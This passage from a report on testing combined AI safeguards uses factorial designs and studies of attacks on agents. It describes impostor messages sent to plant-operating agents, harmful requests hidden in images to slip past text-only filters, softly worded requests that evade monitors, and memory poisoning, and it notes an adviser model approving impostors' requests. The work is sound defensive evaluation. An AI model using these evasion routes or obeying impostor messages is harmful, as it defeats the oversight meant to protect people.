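The four-safeguard stack reduced task completion much less with other models. With the stack in place, the agent completed 19 of 40 harmless tasks with Qwen-Max and 20 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without safeguards, it had completed between 31 and 33 with each model. The size of the loss therefore depended on how the safeguards interacted with the model.

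*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of interaction in a simulated nuclear power plant. Five AI agents operated the plant while an attacker sent them messages, sometimes pretending to be a manager. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six safety functions, such as the ability to remove heat from the core. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, so the result did not depend on an AI grader's judgment.

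The researchers varied two kinds of protection. One was a set of ten guardrails, including checks on who had sent a message and a requirement for two people to approve serious actions. The other was a safety adviser, an agent that reviewed the team's decisions. Even without either protection, fixed rules classified every action and a simulated human had to approve the most serious ones. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded across about 72 sessions per condition.

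| Plant condition and model | Neither | Adviser alone | Guardrails alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Normal, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Accident, GPT-5.4 mini | 23.6% | 40.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Accident, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

In a plant running normally with an adviser, adding the guardrails lowered the ASR by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. With both protections, the ASR expected under Bliss independence is 14% for GPT-5.4 mini, so the measured 1.4% indicates strong synergy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the expected ASR is 29% and the measured ASR was 43.1%, which would be a reversal because the ASR was lower with either protection alone.

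The evidence that the guardrails harmed Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak. The 9.8-point increase represents only seven more successful attacks, 31 instead of 24. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 6 points to an increase of 26. The improvement for GPT-5.4 mini, from 13 successful attacks to 1, is much clearer, with an interval from a 7-point to a 26-point decrease. The difference between the two models' results is also larger than chance would usually produce. But this was the most striking of four such comparisons, and Lee and colleagues caution that it comes from a single run of the experiment.

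The other comparisons don't show a consistent pattern. Without an adviser, the guardrails raised both models' ASR during an accident and lowered it when the plant was running normally. Averaged over all four comparisons, the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4 mini's ASR by 6.9 points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1. The 9-point difference between the models could be due to chance.

One model may also have faced better attacks than the others, because the researchers generated new ones for each model. To avoid this, they replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, but none of those sessions came from the condition with the striking result.

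In the replay, at least one of the four models failed in 50 sessions, and there was no session in which all four failed. The researchers describe this as nearly separate sets of weaknesses, but unrelated failures would give almost the same result. Each model failed in only 9% to 12% of sessions, so by chance alone we would expect about 55 sessions in which at least one model failed and about zero in which all four did.

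Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails' effectiveness depends on how a model writes. The guardrails act on structured requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails did not help, but not why they would make things worse. The adviser also ran on the same model as the operators, so changing the operators' model replaced one of the safeguards. The researchers report that the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser rejected.

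Although the numbers are uncertain, a developer can't assume that guardrails tested with one model will work equally well with the next. A new model may write tool requests differently, rely on different sources or respond differently to a reminder. The four basic measurements therefore apply only to the model that was tested.

### When the model hides a weak filter

A model that refuses harmful requests can make a useless filter look effective, because in many systems the user sees a refusal whether the filter blocked the request or the model declined it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two kinds of refusal by counting the fixed refusal message that replaces the model's answer whenever the filter blocks something.

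They tested a text filter called WildGuard with two models that accept both text and images. The number of requests WildGuard blocked depended on the input it received. The table shows results per 100 harmful requests.

| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
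| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last result can't occur in real use, because a deployed filter receives only what the attacker sends. An evaluator can produce it by accident, since test software often stores the original request next to the disguised one and may give the filter the wrong version.

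The image test shows how the model's own refusals can hide a filter's weakness. One model combined with a filter that could read images gave 100 refusals per 100 requests, 99 of which came from the filter. With a filter that could read only text, the total was still 91, but the model made all of those refusals itself.

The other model, Pixtral, usually answered these requests, so attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a filter. Two text-only filters left the rate at 59% and 61%, while the filter that could read images reduced it to 2%. A developer who chose a text-only filter based on its results with the first model would have had little or no protection against these attacks after switching to Pixtral.

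The model would have refused some of the blocked requests without the filter, so the filter's share of refusals still doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. In one test, the filter blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests, but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48.

This overlap seems to be common. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in more and less explicit versions and sent them to the model Gemma 4 31B and to seven monitors. With the least explicit versions, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Both the model and the monitors missed harmful requests more often when the wording was indirect.

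Combining the monitors did not solve this. Karne focused on 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. With each setup allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless requests, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344, and all seven combined missed 184. Each monitor produced its own verdict, so they didn't interfere with each other. But the combination needed stricter thresholds to keep false alarms down, and the monitors missed too many of the same requests to make up for the detections lost.

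### Safeguards that share a memory

Some agents store information from past conversations, which gives attackers a chance to plant false memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how much four safeguards against this hinder ordinary use. The first searches for known attack phrases, the second checks where a message came from, and the third uses a model to judge whether a message looks suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a model to judge whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves.

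In tests on five long conversations, the stack had no detectable effect on the agent's usefulness other than increasing the number of tokens processed by 4.5%, which is the sum of the 1.5% and 3.0% that the two model-based safeguards added separately. The agent's answers were 4.7 points more accurate with the stack, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because small differences in what the agent stores can change its accuracy a lot. In one conversation, accuracy changed by 9 points with a safeguard that never blocked anything.

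This was a weak test of interference because the safeguards rarely acted. The first two never blocked a message, and the second couldn't have, because the conversations contained no information about where messages came from. The third blocked 9 of 2,250. The test also included no attacks, so the results don't show how the stack would behave when several safeguards respond to the same threat.

An error during setup is more revealing. Each safeguard was a layer of software wrapped around the next, with the memory store at the center. The reranker was designed to access the store directly, but another safeguard was between them, so the reranker failed on every question. The program crashed, and Bhowmik fixed the connection before the runs that produced the results.

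In an earlier version of the software, a safeguard could have failed without anyone noticing. If the safeguard's call to its model kept failing, the software treated the message or memory as safe. Had the reranker failed this way on every question, it would have let every memory through and appeared to have no effect on accuracy, and the evaluator would have reported on four safeguards when only three were working.

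This is the opposite of the problem with the four-safeguard agent stack. A fault that stops the agent from acting will make the stack look secure in a test that counts only successful attacks, whereas a fault that stops a safeguard from acting will make it look free of side effects in a test that uses only harmless requests. Bhowmik now checks that each safeguard has recorded exactly one decision for every message or memory it should have examined. The same check would help in any test of a stack, because evaluators could confirm that every safeguard ran before they interpret the results.

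## What does a factorial experiment show that removing one safeguard at a time does not?

A factorial experiment tests safeguards in every combination, so it shows how each one performs alongside every possible set of the others. Removing one safeguard at a time shows only how each performs alongside all the others, so a conflict between two of them can go unnoticed.

Engineers call the removal test an ablation, and they often use it on AI systems with several parts. *YouRA* (2026), for example, compares a complete research agent with four versions that each lack one component. Every removal significantly lowered the agent's scores, so each component helps when the other three are present. But the four components can be combined in 16 ways, and testing only five of them is not enough to calculate whether any two components interact.

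### How two simpler tests can miss a conflict

Suppose an evaluator measures the ASR for every combination of three safeguards. The numbers are invented.

| Safeguards present | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A | 40% |
| B | 40% |
| C | 60% |
| A and B | 50% |
| A and C | 30% |
| B and C | 30% |
| A, B and C | 20% |

If the evaluator had only added safeguards one at a time to the undefended model, the ASR would have fallen from 80% to 40% with A, 40% with B and 60% with C. If the evaluator had only removed them one at a time from the full stack, the ASR would have risen from 20% to 30% without A, 30% without B and 50% without C. All three safeguards look useful in both tests.

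Neither test shows that A and B together let through more attacks (50%) than either does alone (40%). That requires results for both the pair and one of its members. Adding safeguards one at a time leaves out the pair, and removing them one at a time leaves out A alone.

The ablation also makes C look like the most valuable safeguard, partly because C limits the damage from the conflict between A and B. For example, A might add delimiters that B deletes and C restores.

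A team that misses the conflict and can use only two safeguards might choose A and B because they did best alone, and end up with the worst of the three pairs. The conflict also weakens the full stack, which has an ASR of 20% instead of the 15% that Bliss independence predicts (80 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4).

Adding safeguards one at a time reveals the conflict between A and B only if the evaluator happens to add those two first. In the other four of the six possible orders, every step lowers the ASR. With three safeguards, testing none, each one alone, the full stack, and the full stack with each one removed would cover all eight combinations. With five safeguards, the same tests would cover only 12 of 32.

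*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) measures what different defenses contribute to the security of language-model applications. It acknowledges that a limit on repeated requests could make a refusal filter look stronger by stopping attackers from trying new wordings, and that its design could not detect this. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives the opposite example, in which two components help only together, and uses a reduced factorial design to look for such pairs.

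Testing the full stack and each safeguard alone shows that some safeguards interact, but not which ones. The 23 extra refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed found in their seven-safeguard stack are therefore hard to trace to a particular pair.

### Main effects and interaction contrasts

A full factorial design with *k* safeguards, each on or off, has 2^*k* conditions. Three safeguards need 8 conditions and five need 32. The 13 safeguards that Chen and colleagues studied would need 8,192, even if they were always applied in the same order.

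The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed factorial experiments in the 1920s and 1930s for research on crops (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). Yates defined a factor's main effect as the average change it causes across all combinations of the other factors. For safeguard A, this is the average of four changes, one for each combination of the other safeguards.

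| Other safeguards present | Without A | With A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| B | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| C | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| B and C | 30% | 20% | −10 |

The average is −17.5 percentage points. B causes the same four changes, so its main effect is also −17.5. C's changes are −20, −10, −10 and −30, which also average −17.5. Anyone who saw only the main effects would think the three safeguards were equally good and would have no reason to suspect a conflict.

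The two-way interaction contrast measures how much one safeguard's effect changes when another is present:

contrast = *y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₁ + *y*₀₀

The first digit shows whether A is present (1) or absent (0), and the second shows the same for B. Without C, the contrast for A and B is 50 − 40 − 40 + 80 = +50. With C, it is 20 − 30 − 30 + 60 = +20. This contrast is the additive interaction described earlier, so a positive value means antagonism on the additive scale.

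| Pair | Third safeguard absent | Third safeguard present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +50 | +20 | +35 |
| A and C | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| B and C | +10 | −20 | −5 |

The +10 for A and C reflects only the choice of an additive scale and is not evidence of interference, since the measured ASR is exactly the 30% that Bliss predicts. A and B are antagonistic on either scale, since Bliss predicts 20% and the measured ASR is 50%.

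A three-way interaction is the change in a two-way contrast when a third safeguard is added. For A and B, the contrast falls from +50 to +20, a change of −30. Either of the other pairs gives the same answer, since its contrast falls from +10 to −20. The negative change here means that C eases the conflict between A and B. On the Bliss scale, the pair's ASR is 2.5 times the predicted rate without C and 1.3 times with it.

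### The same results as a regression

An analyst can write all eight results as one equation, in which each letter equals 1 if that safeguard is present and 0 if it is absent:

ASR = 80 − 40A − 40B − 20C + 50AB + 10AC + 10BC − 30ABC

For A and B without C, this gives 80 − 40 − 40 + 50 = 50. The coefficient of A is the effect of using A alone, and the coefficient of AB is the contrast without C.

Many statisticians code an absent factor as −1 instead of 0. The same results then give a different equation:

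ASR = 43.75 − 8.75A − 8.75B − 8.75C + 8.75AB − 1.25AC − 1.25BC − 3.75ABC

The coefficient of A is now half its main effect, and the coefficient of AB is a quarter of the average contrast. Both equations are correct, but a reader who sees only "the effect of A" can't tell whether it is −40, −17.5 or −8.75. Walwyn and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly which effect a study set out to estimate.

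Leaving out the interaction terms is a more serious problem. The best-fitting equation is then 70 − 17.5A − 17.5B − 17.5C, which predicts an ASR of 52.5% for A alone and 35% for A and B together. A team that trusted this equation would add B to A expecting a large drop in ASR, but the ASR would rise from 40% to 50%.

### Changes in size and changes in sign

C lowers the ASR in every context, though the size of the reduction varies from 10 to 30 points. B lowers the ASR in three contexts but raises it when only A is present. Because B's effect changes sign, whether to add it depends on what the stack already contains.

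Changing the scale may remove a difference in the size of a safeguard's effect, but not a difference in its sign. An evaluator should therefore list each safeguard's effect with every combination of the others, as in the table for A, and check for any increase in the ASR that is too large to be due to chance.

### Why Shapley values can hide a harmful pair

Machine learning researchers often use Shapley values to divide credit among the parts of a system. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. *shapiq* (2024) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of what a member adds to different groups.

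One way to calculate it is to average A's effect over every possible order of adding the safeguards. Three safeguards have six orders. In two of them, A comes first and lowers the ASR by 40 points. In another two, A comes last and lowers it by 10. In the remaining two, A comes second, and it raises the ASR by 10 points if added after B or lowers it by 30 if added after C. The average change is (−40 − 40 − 10 − 10 + 10 − 30) / 6 = −20 points.

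The Shapley values of B and C are also −20. The three values add up to −60, the full stack's reduction from 80% to 20%. This makes Shapley values convenient for dividing credit, but here they credit all three safeguards equally even though two of them conflict. *GISExplainer* (2024) points out more generally that a Shapley value is only an average and gives no information about interactions.

A related measure, the Shapley interaction index, does describe pairs. According to *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), a negative index means that two members are redundant and a positive one means that they complement each other. The signs are reversed for ASR. With three safeguards, the index equals the average contrast, which is +35 for A and B. We can tell from this that A and B conflict, but not how much worse the conflict is without C.

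### Testing 32 versions of an agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five components of an AI agent. The components were meant to make the agent more capable, not safer, so the results don't show how often safeguards conflict. But they illustrate what an evaluator can learn from a full factorial design, and how easily an evaluator can mistake noise for a real effect.

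The components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the agent assesses its own work. Each was a block of instructions in the prompt. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions that required combining facts from different articles. The agent used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Liu then repeated 16 combinations ten times.

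Over those ten runs, the agent scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. The results for reflection show how one-at-a-time tests could have missed part of the problem.

| Reflection added to | Change in the single run | Change in the ten-run average |
|---|---|---|
| No other components | 0.047 → 0.050 | Not repeated |
| All four other components | 0.210 → 0.210 | 0.181 → 0.177 |
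| Tool use | 0.284 → 0.212 | 0.233 → 0.193 |
| Tool use and structured reasoning | 0.217 → 0.271 | 0.215 → 0.220 |

Reflection had almost no effect on its own or when added to the other four components, which are the comparisons the two simpler tests would make. Its Shapley value was also close to zero (+0.004). But it lowered the score when Liu added it to tool use alone. That drop also appeared in the ten-run average (*p* = 0.008), although it was one of ten such comparisons.

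The single run showed a large three-way interaction, in which reflection seemed to help when structured reasoning was also present. The gain was 0.054 in that run but 0.005 over ten runs. An evaluator who relied on the single run would have reported a change in sign that may not exist.

Liu also tested math problems and four other models, though not always in every combination. The full set of components never clearly beat the best smaller set. On the math problems, the full set scored 0.24 and the best set of three scored 0.43. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full set scored 0.398 and tool use alone scored 0.396, a difference well within the noise.

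This comparison favors the smaller sets, because Liu could choose the best of as many as 31. Even if all 32 combinations were equally good, the highest-scoring smaller set would usually beat the full one by chance. Tool use's lead on the article questions is more convincing, because it remained significant when Liu excluded the run originally used to pick out tool use.

Liu warns against adding components one at a time and stopping when no addition helps. On the math problems, though, this search would have found the best combination. Tool use alone scored 0.22, adding reflection raised the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.43, the highest score of all. Liu claims the search would stop at tool use alone, but Liu's own results contradict that. The invented example shows why the search can fail elsewhere.

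### A good fit despite apparent sign changes

Liu's regression with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores. Adding terms for all ten pairs raised this to 93.7% but made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fitting. Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive and that developers can assess components independently. This seems to conflict with Liu's warning elsewhere that whether a component helps depends on what is already present. As evidence for the warning, Liu cites 183 violations of diminishing returns in 325 comparisons.

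The good fit comes mainly from tool use, which accounts for 86% of the variation on its own. As Liu notes, the tool instructions also included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without them scored close to zero. Among the 16 agents that had tool use, the main effects of the other four components explain only 37% of the variation, and the rest is interaction or noise. A good overall fit also doesn't rule out a harmful pair. In the invented example, main effects explain 71% of the variation among the eight ASRs, even though A and B together are worse than either alone.

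The 183 violations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them may not be changes in sign. A violation means only that a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained within it. If the effects were perfectly additive and the scores were noisy, about half of the comparisons would be violations by chance. The observed share was 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 66%.

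Liu found that the effect of adding a component changed sign in 18 of the 20 largest violations, but none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the leading example, structured reasoning lowered the score when added to tool use, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when added to planning, tool use and reflection. The combination of all four averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so most of the apparent gain was probably due to chance.

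The data therefore don't establish that the components work independently or that changes in sign are common. An evaluator can look for both with a full factorial design, but still needs enough repeated runs to distinguish them from noise. The evaluator may also need to vary the order of the components. In a preliminary test with planning and tool use, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst.

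### May an evaluator assume that there is no interaction?

Medical researchers have disagreed for decades about how to use factorial trials, and Walwyn and colleagues describe two traditions. In one, researchers use a factorial trial to study two unrelated treatments at once. The British statistician Richard Peto promoted this approach in 1978 as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". For example, a heart attack trial randomly assigned 17,187 patients to receive aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. If neither drug changes the other's effect, every patient provides information about both.

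The other tradition goes back to Fisher and Yates, who used factorial experiments partly to find interactions. Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935 that a main effect could differ greatly from a treatment's effect in the situation that mattered, and that small experiments would rarely detect the interaction that caused the difference. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment could reveal such an interaction.

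Walwyn and colleagues argue that the right analysis depends on the question. Researchers who want to know what each drug does alone can combine the data efficiently only if the drugs don't interact. But those designing a package of measures should include the interactions in the analysis, because they need to know how the parts work together. Evaluating a stack of safeguards is usually the second kind of problem.

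A trial tested two types of text message for smokers, one aimed at improving their ability to quit and the other their opportunity to do so. After a month, 41% of those who received neither type had stopped smoking, compared with 43% for either type alone and 31% for both. The contrast is 31 − 43 − 43 + 41 = −14 points, and because quitting is the goal, the negative sign means antagonism. Neither type did any visible harm alone, and the damage appeared only when people received both, but an analysis without the interaction would suggest that each type slightly discourages quitting.

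Ignoring interactions is common in other fields too. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) reviewed 27 factorial experiments from five leading economics journals. In 19 of them, the main analysis left out interactions. When the reviewers added the missing terms, more than half of the published results lost statistical significance. Some of those results may still be right, because including interactions also makes the estimates of separate effects less precise.

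Walwyn and colleagues cite research showing that testing for an interaction, then dropping it from the analysis if it is not significant, can bias the results even when there is no interaction. In a small safety evaluation, evaluators could easily miss a real conflict this way, then report main effects as though they had ruled it out.

### From effects to a choice of stack

Once an evaluator has estimated the effects, someone has to decide which safeguards to keep. Linda Collins and colleagues, who design health programs with several components, proposed a rule for similar decisions. Designers first keep the components with useful main effects, then reconsider each decision in light of the interactions, starting with the simplest interactions. They can restore a component with no main effect if it works well with another, or drop one with a good main effect if another component weakens it.

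*Optimization of an Information Leaflet to Influence Medication Beliefs* (Green, Hall and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to a leaflet about hormone treatment for breast cancer. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 women, most of whom had never had the disease, to read one of 32 versions, which combined five components in different ways. Only one component, quotes and photographs from patients, had a clear main effect. Diagrams had almost none, but they worked better alongside detailed information about the treatment's benefits. The researchers dropped only the detailed information about side effects, which had weakened the effect of the diagrams.

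The rule depends on a cutoff for deciding which effects matter, and it gives no clear answer when two effects point in opposite directions. Green, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, used a newer method to reanalyze the trial, estimating the outcome for each complete leaflet and choosing the best. They combined three outcomes, weighting beliefs about the medicine most, then knowledge, then satisfaction. The best leaflet had only the patient quotes and the side-effect information that the earlier rule had rejected. It scored 0.668, compared with 0.607 for the leaflet with all five components and 0.547 for the original choice.

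The different outcomes explain only part of this change. Applied to beliefs alone, as in the first analysis, the newer method chose three components instead of four. According to Walwyn and colleagues, the framework that introduced the screening rule no longer recommends it.

Comparing complete stacks also works well for safeguards. In the invented example, the screening rule would first keep A, B and C because their main effects are equally good. The contrast of +35 would then be a reason to consider dropping A or B, but not enough to decide. Comparing the eight ASRs directly shows that the full stack is safest, at 20%, and that if a team can run only two safeguards, the safest choice is C with either A or B.

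The team could include false refusals and cost in the same comparison, but it should decide how much weight to give each before seeing the results. In the leaflet study, giving satisfaction more weight than knowledge changed the winner.

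## How can many safeguards be tested without running every combination?

An evaluator can test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations and infer the rest, but only by assuming that some interactions are too small to matter. Thirteen safeguards form 8,192 subsets, or 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four safeguards. Chen and colleagues ran 280 tests on each configuration in their main experiment. At that rate, covering every subset would take about 2.3 million tests, and covering every ordered stack would take about 5.3 million.

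The evaluator could instead run every combination fewer times. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), a fractional design and a full design with the same total number of tests are equally precise if each effect is the same for every test. Chen and colleagues' main experiment had 18,480 tests, enough to run each of the 8,192 combinations twice. Two tests reveal almost nothing about a single combination, but the evaluator could still compare the 8,192 tests that include a given safeguard with the 8,192 that don't.

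A fraction therefore saves the most when each configuration is expensive to prepare, as with safety training, where each one may require another model.

### How a conflict can look like a bad safeguard

The smallest useful example is a half fraction of three safeguards, A, B and C, which needs four configurations instead of eight. We write +1 for a present safeguard and −1 for an absent one. The evaluator tries every combination of A and B, and sets C to their product.

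Suppose that C does nothing, while A and B conflict. The ASR is 80% with neither, 40% with either one and 50% with both.

| A | B | C = A × B | Safeguards present | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | C | 80% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | A | 40% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | B | 40% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | A, B and C | 50% |

The average ASR is 65% with C and 40% without it, so C appears to raise the ASR by 25 points. The whole difference comes from the interaction between A and B, and equals half their interaction contrast of +50. C is present exactly when A and B have the same setting, so no analysis of these four results could separate C's effect from that interaction. This mixing of effects in a reduced experiment is called aliasing.

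The other four configurations (none, A and B, A and C, B and C) produce the opposite error, making C appear to lower the ASR by 25 points.

Aliasing can also hide a useful safeguard. In the earlier factorial example, C lowered the ASR by 17.5 points on average. If the evaluator had tested only each safeguard alone and the full stack, the ASRs would have been 40% for A, 40% for B, 60% for C and 20% for the full stack. The average would have been 40% both with and without C, so C would have appeared to have no effect.

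Some false effects come only from the choice of scale. If A and B matched the Bliss prediction, the ASR with both would be 20%, and a useless C would still seem to raise the average ASR by 10 points. Analyzing the logarithm of the ASR removes this error, because Bliss effects add up on that scale, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a real conflict between A and B.

### Sixteen configurations for five safeguards

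With five safeguards, a half fraction has 16 configurations, and its aliasing is much less harmful. The evaluator keeps only the combinations whose five settings multiply to +1. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABCDE, where I stands for a column of +1s.

Multiplying an effect by ABCDE and cancelling any letter that appears twice gives the effect it is mixed with. For example, AB × ABCDE leaves CDE, so the interaction between A and B is mixed with the three-way interaction of C, D and E.

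| Main effect | Mixed with | Pair | Mixed with | Pair | Mixed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BCDE | AB | CDE | BD | ACE |
| B | ACDE | AC | BDE | BE | ACD |
| C | ABDE | AD | BCE | CD | ABE |
| D | ABCE | AE | BCD | CE | ABD |
| E | ABCD | BC | ADE | DE | ABC |

If interactions among three or more safeguards are negligible, the evaluator can estimate all five main effects and all ten pair interactions from these 16 configurations.

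Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this design to test five published improvements to a small language model. Each of the 16 configurations required a separate training run, and Sengupta trained them all twice with different random seeds. The ten interaction estimates from the two sets of runs had a correlation of 0.94, so they are not mostly noise. However, repeating the runs cannot show which interaction caused each estimate, because the same effects are aliased in both sets.

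The 16 configurations are the five single safeguards, the ten sets of three and the full stack. They leave out the undefended system, which an evaluator would normally want as a baseline. The other 16 configurations include the undefended system, the ten pairs and the five sets of four, but not the full stack.

Neither half contains two configurations that differ by only one safeguard. For example, A alone is in one half and A with B is in the other. An evaluator who runs only one half therefore can't observe a reversal directly and has to calculate the missing result from a model that ignores higher-order interactions.

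Sengupta's results illustrate the problem. One of the five changes, an attention gate, improved the model when Sengupta added it to the plain baseline, which was run outside the fraction. But averaged over the 16 configurations, the gate had almost no effect. Sengupta warns that this doesn't mean removing the gate from the complete model would help, because the fraction didn't include the complete model without the gate.

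### Choosing a resolution

A fraction's resolution measures how serious its aliasing is. It equals the number of letters in the shortest product that the design holds constant. The three-safeguard fraction holds ABC constant, so it has resolution III, and the five-safeguard fraction has resolution V. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, describe which effects remain mixed together at each resolution. The last column gives the smallest standard fraction for 13 safeguards.

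| Resolution | Main effects | Pair interactions | Configurations for 13 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | At least one is mixed with a pair interaction | Mixed with main effects | 16 |
| IV | Clear of pair interactions | At least two are mixed with each other | 32 |
| V | Clear of pair interactions | Clear of main effects and each other | 256 |

Resolution V is the minimum for identifying which pairs of safeguards conflict. A resolution IV design can detect a conflict but may not show which pair is responsible. For example, a half fraction of four safeguards can't separate the AB interaction from the CD interaction, so a large positive contrast could mean that A conflicts with B or that C conflicts with D. The evaluator would have to test the suspected pairs directly. The design could also miss both interactions if they cancel each other.

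Woods and Lewis note that resolution V designs usually take too many runs for a screening study, in which researchers look for the few factors that matter. Researchers most commonly use resolution III designs for screening, and these are much better suited to finding useful safeguards than to finding conflicts between safeguards.

### Plackett–Burman and fold-over designs

A Plackett–Burman design can estimate the main effects of 11 safeguards with only 12 configurations. Each safeguard is on in six of them, and each of the four on/off combinations of any two safeguards appears three times. This balance keeps one safeguard's main effect from distorting the estimate of another's.

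Interactions between pairs of safeguards still distort the estimated main effects. In the 12-run design, each safeguard's estimate includes part of all 45 pair interactions that don't involve it. Each interaction shifts the estimates for the nine safeguards outside the pair by a third of its size. The conflict that gave C a false effect of 25 points would shift each of nine estimates by about 8 points, up or down.

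Because the aliasing is only partial, statistical methods can sometimes identify which interaction caused such a pattern. This works only if there are few interactions, since 12 results can't distinguish among many of the 55 possible pairs. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* suggests a fractional factorial or Plackett–Burman design as the natural next step for larger sets of defenses. However, a Plackett–Burman design is a weak choice for finding synergy or antagonism unless the evaluator plans follow-up tests.

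A fold-over can extend the design by repeating every configuration with each safeguard's on/off setting reversed. In the three-safeguard example, this adds the missing half, and the false effects of +25 and −25 cancel. A folded 12-run design has 24 configurations and separates every main effect from the pair interactions. The pair interactions remain mixed with each other, so the evaluator learns which safeguards help on average but not which ones conflict.

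An evaluator can also build a fold-over by testing no safeguards, each safeguard alone, the full stack, and the full stack with each safeguard removed in turn. This takes 28 configurations for 13 safeguards and lets the evaluator compare each safeguard's effect when used alone with its effect when added to all the others.

In the earlier factorial example, A cut the ASR by half when used alone (80% to 40%) but by only a third when added last (30% to 20%). C cut it by a quarter when used alone and by 60% when added last. Under Bliss independence, each safeguard would cut the ASR by the same fraction both times, so A and C must each interact with at least one other safeguard, though these results don't show which. A safeguard that conflicts with one partner but benefits from another might show no change, because the two effects can cancel out.

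### D-optimal designs

Standard fractions may not suit tests where some combinations are impossible or some safeguards have more than two versions. An evaluator can use a D-optimal design instead. The evaluator lists the effects to estimate, and a computer searches for the configurations that give the most precise estimates of those effects as a group. If *X* is a table with one row per configuration and one column per effect, the computer maximizes the determinant of *X*ᵀ*X*, which minimizes the joint uncertainty of the estimates.

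With *d* on/off safeguards, there are 1 + *d*(*d* + 1)/2 quantities to estimate, counting the overall average, the main effects and the pair interactions. For 13 safeguards that is 92, so the design needs at least 92 configurations. It can detect any effect on the evaluator's list, but an effect left off the list may distort the estimates of the others without the evaluator noticing.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used this approach for systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. Eight design choices, each with two to five options, gave 30,720 possible systems. The researchers planned a D-optimal set of 242 systems, slightly more than the minimum of 232 needed to estimate every main effect and pair interaction.

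The researchers got results from only 167 runs. Twelve others failed, and the researchers dropped another 63 because those runs used a slow indexing method that had shown no benefit when tested separately. As a result, the researchers could no longer estimate every pairwise interaction.

Evaluators could compare a whole system's results with predictions from separate tests. For example, based on separate tests, the three most helpful search techniques should together have improved results by 47%, but a system that combined them improved results by 17%. This comparison shows a shortfall but doesn't identify every pair of techniques responsible. To identify those pairs, evaluators should plan enough extra configurations that the analysis still works if some of them fail.

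*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent from safety engineering. Its framework guided the development of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in traffic jams. Engineers list conditions that might affect a sensor, then use a fractional, Plackett–Burman or other efficient design to find out on a test track which ones matter. They use D-optimal algorithms when they can't test some combinations, such as rain inside a tunnel.

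### Covering arrays

Software testers often want to know only whether any two settings cause a failure when combined. They use a covering array, a set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings at least once. For 13 on/off safeguards, seven configurations are enough.

A covering array works well for obvious faults. For example, the faulty connection that crashed Bhowmik's program would have shown up in any configuration that included both safeguards involved. But a covering array may miss a fault that occurs only when three safeguards are combined, and a crash can hide other faults in the same configuration.

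A covering array also can't reliably measure a change in the attack success rate (ASR). For three or more safeguards, an evaluator can build one by testing the undefended system and then the full stack with each safeguard removed in turn. These tests include all four on/off combinations of every pair, but none uses a single safeguard alone, so the evaluator can't check whether A and B together perform worse than A alone.

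### Testing the order of safeguards

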